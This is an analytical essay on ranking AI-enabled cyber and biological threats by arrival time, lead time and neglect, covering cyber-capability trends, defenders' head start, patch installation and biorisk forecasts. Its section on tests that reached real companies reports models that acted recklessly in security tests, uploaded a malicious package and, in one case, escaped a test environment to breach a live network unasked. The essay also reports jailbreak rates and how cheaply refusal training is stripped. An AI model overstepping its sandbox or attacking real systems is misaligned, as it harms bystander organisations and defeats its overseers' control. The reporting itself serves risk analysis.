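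When an interviewer made a similar point to Vaintrob, she replied that governments are clearly investing too little in cybersecurity, and that she also worried about biology companies. Her reply suggests that $r$ in the formula should measure the work that will protect a particular group of users, which may be small for a public hospital even when it is enormous for a bank.

Logarithmic returns may not fit cyber defence either. Cotton-Barratt limited them to one-off problems of unknown difficulty, and contrasted these with tasks such as giving every child a laptop, which are hard but have a predictable cost. Inventing a system that finds software flaws by itself is arguably a one-off problem. A follow-up essay by Cotton-Barratt extended this reasoning to fields made up of such problems, so it could also cover much of security research. Installing the system in thousands of hospitals is closer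 to handing out laptops. The thousandth hospital may benefit as much as the first, so earlier spending need not reduce the value of the next installation.

The answer depends heavily on how fast returns diminish. With the 2015 medians, logarithmic returns favour the early problem by a ratio of 3.3. If the benefit grew with the square root of the work, the ratio would be about 1.04, roughly a tie. If each unit of work did the same good regardless of the total, the ratio would be 0.33, favouring the late problem by a factor of three. Neglect therefore adds less support to the deadline argument when the work is repetitive, although repetitive work may still be worth doing for its own sake.

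### The latest date to start

The model also leaves out lead times. In the model, any work done before the deadline counts as useful, but some biological defences, such as vaccine factories, can take years to build. If a factory takes four years and the pandemic comes in three, starting it today won't help unless it can also produce something useful before it is finished.

A threat that arrives later can have the more urgent deadline if its defence takes longer to build. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cyberattack becomes likely in month 12 and the repair system takes three months to build and install. Work must start by month 9. If a pandemic becomes likely in month 40 and a mask stockpile takes 36 months, work on the stockpile must start by month 4, five months before work on the repair system. People applying the deadline argument should therefore rank threats by arrival date minus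 lead time. Anyone who ranks them by arrival date alone will tend to favour software, which is often quick to build, and neglect physical defences until it is too late to finish them.

The forum essay *Which questions can't we punt?* argued that researchers planning for AI should postpone questions that later researchers, with AI's help, will be able to answer better. One commenter agreed about questions that need only thought, but warned that the argument doesn't apply to preparations with unavoidable delays, such as biological monitoring and defences.

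The argument in that essay also affects the $r$ term for later AI risks. Cotton-Barratt expected late problems to receive more work because there would be more years to work on them and the world would be richer. AI labour could multiply that total, perhaps a hundredfold, but nobody knows whether it will do so in time. Another commenter calculated the effect, assuming logarithmic returns. If there is a 50% chance that later AI work makes today's work on a topic unnecessary, that topic should receive about half as much effort now as an equally important topic without that prospect. If the chance is 90%, it should receive about a tenth as much. On this reasoning, the prospect of AI help justifies shifting effort towards early threats, but not abandoning the late ones.

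### Is the soonest threat the worst?

We can't infer how large a danger is from how soon it will arrive. EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a short overview of this debate, notes that later risks might be larger. If a late danger is ten times as bad as an early one and the other ratios match Cotton-Barratt's medians, the early danger's advantage falls from 3.3 to 0.33.

The case for putting cyber defence first is probably weakest when we consider how bad each threat would be. A cyberattack on hospitals could kill many people, but society would probably recover, whereas it could not recover from a permanent AI takeover. An engineered pandemic could fall anywhere between the two. Anyone arguing for defending against the earliest threat first therefore needs to estimate the harm from each threat, because a small difference in arrival dates can't outweigh a very large difference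 in harm.

A Forethought research note published in January 2026 examined a version of this objection, using three dates by which AI might do all of the research that improves AI: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. People often argue that the earliest scenario deserves the most attention because the danger is greater and fewer people will have prepared for it. But the value of preventing an AI takeover also depends on how well the future would go afterwards. If such early progress also comes with a greater risk that a handful of people seize control, preventing an AI takeover does less good.

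Two researchers each estimated the value of a future without an AI takeover. One rated it 29% higher in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario, and the other 54% higher. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Both researchers rated the 2045 scenario lower than the 2035 one, mainly because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. They called the exercise rough and said they might have ranked a different scenario first if they had made the estimates on another day.

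Despite the objection, even Forethought concluded that experienced people who can start direct work immediately should probably focus on the early scenarios, because they can reduce the risk by more there. It thought funders should focus on scenarios closer to 2035, since large sums take time to spend well and money has more uses once there are organisations to receive it. People who agree about every threat could therefore choose different priorities depending on whether they have skills or money to offer.

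Defending against early threats may also make later ones easier to handle. A pandemic that weakened democratic institutions would leave governments less able to handle the arrival of very advanced AI. Forethought expects that stronger information security would also make it easier to avoid a race to build advanced AI. These effects give near threats more weight than their death tolls alone would, though nobody has estimated how much more.

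### Can a general tool beat direct work?

Cotton-Barratt's formula gives the value of an ordinary unit of work on each problem. He warned that comparisons of particular projects should also consider how much each one multiplies the effort put into it. If an hour spent on a forecasting tool led other people to do ten hours of good work on later dangers, that would outweigh the early threat's advantage of a factor of 3.3. Ord's hundredfold estimate for early movement building would easily outweigh it too.

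But that kind of growth takes time. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, whose members try to find the most useful ways to help others, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, an hour of effort would be worth between 1.2 and 1.6 hours after two years, and between 2.6 and 9.3 hours after ten. Such an investment would barely beat direct work on a threat two years away, but could easily beat it on one ten years away. A small field could grow faster, but a near deadline still leaves few years for that growth to compound.

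Funders face the same trade-off when they choose between investing money and spending it. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a tool to calculate the best spending schedule. They tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. The actual rate was at most 3%. In most cases, the best schedule did 5% to 15% better than spending only the interest. Their results support spending sooner on AI risk, but don't show which danger to address or which tool to fund.

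AI tools can also multiply effort without waiting for a movement to grow, by putting large amounts of AI labour to work. In the 2025 roadmap that Cotton-Barratt co-wrote, Forethought argues that speeding up useful AI applications will often do more good than direct technical work, because it can direct much more intellectual labour and few people have explored it. This argument supports defences as well as forecasting tools, since the roadmap also covers AI applications for specific risks. For example, a system that finds and repairs flaws in thousands of hospitals multiplies its builders' effort without first having to change a minister's mind.

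The roadmap also keeps part of the 2015 reasoning. In its appendices, Forethought advises people to aim for speed-ups that bring benefits soon, because the near future is easier to predict and the technology will have changed less by then. For the team with one project, that advice would favour a negotiation assistant for diplomats to use in talks already scheduled over one for a treaty that no government has proposed.

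## How soon do AI-enabled cyberattacks arrive, and does a head start help?

The deadline argument depends on when each threat arrives, and some AI-enabled cyberattacks are already here. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, all of them exploited kinds of weakness that defenders already knew about. A criminal with a model that can break into a well-defended network by itself would be a bigger problem. Models can already do this in tests, so the remaining question is when criminals will have one.

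### How fast are the skills growing?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for the government, tracks the length of the tasks that models can finish alone. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method. Staff collect self-contained security tasks and define each task's length as the time a human expert would need. They timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. They then run each model on all the tasks and calculate the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They fit an exponential curve to these lengths for the best models at each date.

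AISI's November 2025 curve doubled every eight months, nearly a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026, its estimated doubling time for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase in a year. Leaving out any one model keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that the independent group Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and got 5.7 months for the period since 2024.

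Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than AISI's trend predicted, but AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend because its tasks are too short. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and the newest models finish nearly all of those. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length.

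Tests on simulated company networks are closer to real attacks. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and $429 of computing, and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and $168.

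The conditions were easier than a real attacker would face. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Real products also seem to be harder targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing firm Irregular, reports that on challenges using real software and hardware, success at the "hard" level rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

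### What have attackers done so far?

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services, lists the main cases. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported the first large espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely by itself. By mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country.

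Ordinary criminals were slower to change their methods. Software makers issued patches (fixes for security flaws) at record rates over the summer of 2026, but officials saw no comparable rise in attacks. In September, the security writer Adrian Sanabria argued in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) that criminals still make plenty of money from flaws several years old, so they have little reason to look for new ones. He also expected them to adopt AI quickly if it could do the whole job for them.

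The NCSC's November report fits both halves of that prediction. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model run an attack. Developers had built the frameworks so that companies could test their own defences, but attackers combined them with cheap open-weight models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The frameworks worked faster than human attackers and searched more thoroughly, but they gave a typical attacker no new abilities. They were also noisy and so easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later ones might not be.

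This may be a poor guide to the next two years. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the NCSC considers it "highly likely" that a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure will use AI-powered malware by 2028.

### Tests that reached real companies

In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got into real systems during security tests. Anthropic disclosed four cases between late July and early September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings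 were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Google said that its Gemini model had breached three companies.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most of these cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. The exception was an intrusion in July at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. According to Booz Allen, the model found previously unknown flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's live network. So at least one model has done outside a laboratory roughly what GPT-6.2 Astra did in Zero Energy, and nobody had asked it to attack Hugging Face. The other incidents show more about how many companies still have weaknesses that an automated search will find than about the models' skill.

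### The defender's window

The most capable models are closed, so their developers can block dangerous requests and choose who gets early access. This gives defenders a head start, which lasts until attackers can get an open-weight model with the same skills and remove its refusals.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities (Lee and Barry 2026, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*). The estimate uses an index that combines the results of many cybersecurity tests into one score. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the highest score of any open-weight model, at 160. That put it between GPT-5.4, which came out in March and scored 157, and GPT-5.5, which came out in April and scored 162. By October, closed models had reached 171 (all scores from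 Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

This method overstates the time defenders had because it counts back from October, when GLM-5.3 had already been public for some weeks. Z.ai announced the model in mid-August, before releasing its weights, and by 17 September the US government had assessed it as an open-weight model. Counting from one release to the other gives a window of roughly four to six months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, said that models like Mythos Preview had reached malicious actors within five months of Mythos Preview's announcement.

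Other estimates are similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two other Chinese models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, had cyber skills similar to those of a closed model from February.

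If task lengths keep doubling every 4.7 months, a model six to seven months behind the best closed models can handle tasks only about 35% to 40% as long. That lead is useful but short. GPT-6 Astra was available by October 2026, so if the gap holds, an open-weight model that can break into a network like Zero Energy would arrive by about May 2027.

Defenders can also lose their head start early against some attackers, because illegal resellers already sell access to closed models and a developer's safeguards may fail. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI also found that the safeguards on the earlier GLM-5.2 allowed it to help develop attacks.

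### One flaw, from discovery to installation

A head start helps only if defenders finish the repair before it ends. Firefox, the web browser made by Mozilla, is the best-documented example.

AI has changed the discovery of software flaws the most. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox flaws in February 2026, more than all sources reported in any month of 2025, according to Anthropic. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla then got early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

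Next, someone has to verify that a reported flaw is real. False reports waste the time of the few people who know the code well. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits the improvement to both stronger models and better ways of steering them and filtering out bad reports. For the earlier batch, Mozilla's staff still had to show Anthropic's researchers which findings deserved a bug report.

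Writing patches is also getting faster. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

Then the patch has to reach users before attackers use the published fix to build an attack. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026, *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*).

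Firefox can send an update to hundreds of millions of people. Hospitals find updating much harder, because an update might stop a scanner or a records system from working, so staff have to check it first and choose a time to install it. The NCSC says that even state-linked hackers often exploit flaws that already have a patch. Some organisations also use equipment that its maker no longer supports, so no patch will come and they have to replace it or keep it off the main network.

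| Step | What AI speeds up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Searching large amounts of code | Getting access to the strongest models |
| Verification | Filtering out false reports | Experts' judgement on doubtful cases |
| Patch | Drafting and testing a fix | Review by the people who maintain the software |
| Installation | Listing outdated systems, testing updates on copies | Staff time, approval for downtime, equipment with no patch |

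Suppose defenders have 22 weeks before attackers get a model that can find a flaw, and verifying and patching it takes six. A browser that updates itself a week later is safe by week 7. A hospital that installs updates twice a year might wait until week 32, ten weeks after attackers get the model. But if attackers already have a model that can work backwards from a patch, the hospital is exposed from week 6, when the patch comes out, and could stay exposed for 26 weeks. These timings are invented, but they show how faster patching can leave slow installers worse off, and that the head start protects them only if it covers installation too.

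### What did early access achieve?

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models. The British government planned a four-week pilot, Project DROMOS, that used AI to search public networks for weaknesses. It extended the pilot to live systems, where the project found hundreds of possible problems, some critical.

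These counts of flaws found don't measure how many organisations installed the fixes or how many attacks the fixes prevented. Repair can also take far more labour than discovery. If each of the 10,000 flaws took two working days to check and fix, the total would be about 90 person-years, not counting installation. The strain was visible by October, when a run of critical-flaw disclosures became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that cyber first responders were overstretched, and takes the strain as a sign that the system is working.

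Firefox is the strongest evidence that a head start helps, because one organisation controls nearly every step from finding a flaw to releasing the update. Early access did much less to address the weaknesses behind the autumn attacks. The NCSC says that established good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen, and recommending that practice did not require Mythos Preview.

The value of early access also depends on which defenders a company includes. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to investigate its own breach after safeguards on US models blocked its requests. Releasing open weights ends defenders' head start over attackers, but it also helps defenders who had no early access.

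### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely for now. An attack either works or it doesn't, and AI systems do well when they get such a clear signal. Defenders often don't get one, because after a quiet month they may not know whether their protection worked or nobody attacked. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, while a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption the defender wanted to avoid. A person therefore has to approve each risky change and answer for it.

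Defenders can avoid part of this problem by searching for flaws in a copy of their own software, where they get the same clear signal as an attacker and mistakes are harmless. Mozilla's results come from this kind of work. Chismon's argument applies much more strongly to changing live systems, which hospitals are slow to do.

In its annual review, published in November, the NCSC nevertheless expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders. They own the systems, so they can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. The two views are compatible because Chismon was describing the present and the NCSC was describing a longer period. The NCSC adds that defenders will need investment and disciplined adoption to benefit from the advantage, and many organisations have put off both for years.

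Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that the industry had long considered it unrealistic to eliminate every serious flaw, and had tried only to make attacks too expensive for most attackers. Mozilla now thinks defenders can "win, decisively", and hopes AI will find the remaining flaws faster than programmers add new ones. Lambert also expects the number of discovered flaws to level off, but only after a long time.

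The Firefox figures are a reason for caution about how soon that will happen. Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in February, and a stronger model helped Mozilla fix 423 bugs in April. Mozilla also improved its search methods over those months, so the stronger model doesn't account for the whole increase. But even after a defender fixes everything that one generation of models can find, the next may find more. The defender would have to repeat the search with each new generation and finish before open-weight models catch up.

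On this evidence, AI probably helps defenders more than attackers when software has well-staffed developers and updates itself, but it helps attackers more when the target is an organisation that patches slowly or can't patch at all. Those organisations may remain exposed for years after Firefox is safe.

### Where would extra money help?

Companies already pay for much of the easier work. Gartner projects $244 billion in security spending for 2026. The British government has allotted £70 million to a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses across the economy, and £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents. Together, these public programmes come to about $173 million, or 0.07% of Gartner's figure.

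Finding flaws in popular commercial software is therefore a poor choice for a charity. The vendors want to do it, AI companies want to sell it to them, and one run against a simulated network costs a few hundred dollars at most. jyn.dev's *a year to fix security* praises Glasswing and a similar programme called Daybreak for working with companies, foundations and governments, but notes that both became paid products after their initial funding. If a vendor would have bought the same search a month later, the charity has sped it up by a month.

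Open-source software is more neglected, because many companies rely on programs whose maintainers receive little or no money. Z.ai has offered to scan such projects for bugs with a model. Maintainers still have to check the reports, so a funder would probably do more good by paying for their time than for another scan.

The largest gap is among organisations that are slow to install fixes, such as public hospitals and small firms. Horne blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap", and the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, wrote in 2025 that people know how to build secure products but lack the commercial incentives. The British government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that insecure products cause. A liability law could change how a whole industry behaves, which no charity could afford to do hospital by hospital, but it would take time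 to pass and do little for equipment already in use.

For the team with one project, the hospital repair system should therefore focus on getting patches installed, because another tool for finding flaws would add little. A tool that lists a hospital's outdated systems, tests each patch on a copy and prepares a way to undo it could shorten the wait before installation from months to weeks. Chismon warns that autonomous defence is not ready for organisations to rely on, and the NCSC advises them to start with low-risk uses, so hospital staff would still approve each change. The tool would help less with an unsupported scanner, which the hospital needs money to replace, but it could identify which machines to take off the main network first.

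## How soon could AI help cause a pandemic, and which defences take longest?

Defenders against cyberattacks can study real incidents, but nobody appears to have used AI to cause a disease outbreak. Estimates of when that could happen therefore rely on knowledge tests, experiments with volunteers and the judgement of specialists. Much of the disagreement is about how much a lack of knowledge stops people from making biological weapons, since a chatbot can supply that knowledge.

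### What do the models know?

The Virology Capabilities Test has probably changed more minds than any other result. Its questions describe virology experiments that have gone wrong, often with an image, and list up to about ten explanations. A person or model gets the mark only by picking every correct one. According to Wiblin's summary of his January 2026 interview with Richard Moulange, expert virologists scored 22% on questions in their own speciality, teams of experts scored about 40%, and the best AI model of early 2025 scored about 45%.

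Specialists had long reassured governments that the main barrier to biological weapons was tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that textbooks leave out. A model that can explain a failed experiment better than a virologist has some of that know-how, but it can't give anyone the manual skill to do the work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents an AI model, likewise treats the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

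A model's knowledge matters only if people can use it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured uplift, which is how much AI help improves a person's performance on a task. They gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI outscored experts without it. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favour the novices.

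The models often did better alone than the novices did using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models. Despite the safeguards, nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused.

### What happened in a laboratory?

The largest laboratory trial gave a much less alarming result. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory to attempt tasks modelled on producing a virus. It randomly assigned them access to either the leading AI models, with safety filters switched off, or only the internet. Neither group received technical guidance. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6%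 of the internet group. Experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) had predicted 27% and 12%.

That amounts to four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants with AI did better on some of the finer measures, getting further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When all the tasks were pooled in a statistical model, AI was estimated to make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading.

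Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research institute RAND. They looked closely at one task in which participants had to choose materials and a method before doing any work by hand. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of those 60 as choosing correctly, but the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong materials in their last attempt and four more had used the wrong method. That left 29 with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

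So bad advice from the models explains part of the failure that observers had blamed on poor manual skill. The 41% probably overstates how well an average novice would do with good advice, since those who chose correctly may have been more able to begin with. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered. They checked the newer models' advice but did not repeat the laboratory work, so the uplift from current models is still unknown. The 2025 result is a weak reason to assume that it is small.

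Moulange told Wiblin that the field has worried too much about novices. A beginner may fail even with excellent advice and a leading expert hardly needs any, so AI should help most the people in between, who have real skill but also gaps. Anthropic's trials with PhD-level biologists fit this pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them little uplift, Claude 4 Opus gave them a meaningful amount, and Claude 4.5 Opus brought them close to a limit that Anthropic had set in advance as critical. Far fewer people have PhD-level skill than have none, which limits the number of possible attackers, but those who have it also need less help.

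### How do developers rate their own models?

The forum essay *how to solve ai biosecurity* recounts how developers had already raised their risk ratings in 2025. It reports that in December 2024 a team from several universities and companies concluded that the models then available posed no immediate biological risk. By April 2025 OpenAI judged that its models were approaching its "high risk" level. In May Anthropic published a trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance 2.53-fold on tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon, and the company put the model under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier trials of this kind had tiny samples, perhaps eight to ten people.

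Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses two thresholds. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could do the work of the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that its model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". The versions released in November keep strong biology safeguards for the general public, but biomedical organisations can apply for a less restricted version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

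SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), based on outside testing this autumn, found OpenAI's newest model highly capable in biology. Changes from earlier models were mixed, with no distinct jump in capability.

A CB-1 rating is a developer's judgement about what its model could do for someone who already wants a weapon. It doesn't account for how many such people exist or whether they have a laboratory, the two factors that specialists who expect little change from AI emphasise most.

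### Why are biological attacks so rare?

Abi Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*. She counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. The professionals gave her several reasons why such attacks are rare, and AI affects some of these reasons much more than others.

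The tests and trials address how hard biological weapons are to make, and that difficulty looks like a weaker barrier than it did in 2024. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and their SecureBio colleagues argue that people lump together very different skills. Someone can learn basic manual techniques in weeks and common troubleshooting in weeks to months, while diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. The team thinks the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills. The Active Site trial is some evidence against this view, since most participants failed to finish in eight weeks, though bad advice from the models was partly to blame.

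Few people have access to the equipment, materials and long stretch of unsupervised time that an attacker needs. Two experts estimated for Olvera how many people in the United States have the means and the skill. One said 6,000 to 10,000 in universities alone, and the other said 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly over how hard the hardest step is and whether colleagues would notice. None of the uplift studies tested access, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials. Automation might eventually affect access more than chatbots do. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the instruments. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare its supplies and fix some failures, and Turner points out that its creators did not show that a novice could do dangerous work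 with it.

Biological weapons are also a poor choice for most purposes. An attacker can't time or aim an epidemic, or vaccinate their own side without giving the plan away. For nearly any goal, a bomb or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable, and Olvera notes that AI makes those easier too. Tests of a model's knowledge don't measure these drawbacks, which I expect to matter most to ordinary terrorists.

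This reason applies less well to states, to people who want mass death for its own sake, and to a misaligned AI system. Moulange cites the US State Department's assessment that Russia, Iran and North Korea are all pursuing biological weapons, although a state may pursue such weapons without ever using them. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions five cases that Anthropic disclosed. In each, someone concealed which country they were in and tried to get Claude to help make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. People hide their location for many reasons, so the cases are weak evidence of any plan to attack.

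A laboratory accident could cause a pandemic without anyone intending harm. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* points out that AI is likely to increase the amount of biological work and the number of people attempting it, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories outside the usual safety systems. Most laboratory accidents do little harm, but an argument that the risk is low because terrorists have poor judgement does not cover accidents caused by careless researchers.

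### What do forecasters expect?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts and 22 superforecasters of the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

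If the experts' forecast was right, the risk is now about 1.5% a year. Moulange similarly estimates a 1–2% chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026, and he expects the annual risk to rise. But experts who thought the test result was at least five years away may have been imagining AI that was also far better at everything else. Forecasters expected high test scores to come later than they did, and they expected much more uplift in the Active Site laboratory trial than it found. This suggests that they overestimated how closely test scores and laboratory results go together. The 1.5% estimate was therefore probably too high for the models that first met the forecast's condition.

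*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, uses historical cases and expert opinion to estimate the yearly chance of an epidemic, counting only those caused by a lone attacker. The chance rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. The report estimates that this would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. In the Active Site trial, the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group, so the trial gives no evidence that mid-2025 models meet this condition. However, the top of its confidence interval corresponds to a rise of nearly 11 percentage points, so it can't quite rule out an effect that large.

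The forecast probabilities fall steeply as the event gets worse. An earlier set, quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), was for an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity, about 80 million people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median forecast of four leading AI models for a catastrophe of any kind that kills at least 10% of humanity.

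| Source | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 in 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches the top team of virologists |
| Moulange, in Wiblin's summary | AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 | 1–2% |
| *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker, per year | 0.15%, or 1.0% with the AI capabilities described |
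| *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* | Engineered pathogen killing over 1% of people by 2030 | 0.25% (superforecasters), 1.22% (experts) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI models | Any catastrophe killing at least 10% of people by the end of 2030 | 1.1% |

We can't tell from the historical record which of these is right. Even if the risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths had been 1.5% in every one of the past 45 years, there would be about a 51% chance of seeing none.

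### Which defences take longest?

On these figures, the biological risk is already above zero and probably rising, rather than arriving on a single date. Having a defence ready a year sooner therefore removes part of the risk in that extra year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly risk is 1.5% in 2027 and climbs to 4% by 2030. Bringing a quick defence forward from 2028 to 2027 would reduce the 1.5% risk, while bringing a slow one forward from 2031 to 2030 would reduce the 4% risk. If the two work equally well, speeding up the slow one removes more risk, provided that work on it starts now.

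Screening DNA orders is among the quickest defences to put in place. Companies that make DNA to order check who the customer is and whether the sequence looks dangerous. The software exists and some companies could start within months, so the slow part is passing laws that cover the rest. According to Wiblin's summary, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the British think tank where Moulange worked, found that compulsory screening would be worth its cost even if only the UK adopted it. The United States requires screening for federally funded research, and the EU's planned Biotech Act includes it as an option.

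If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%, falling back to 0.4% if developers prevented jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and governments made screening compulsory. The fuller version of that scenario also required developers to keep the strongest models' weights private, which will be hard to maintain. Moulange says anyone can cheaply undo the refusal training of an open-weight model. Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training is harder to undo, since putting the knowledge back costs hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing, but he expects that to fall to thousands within two years.

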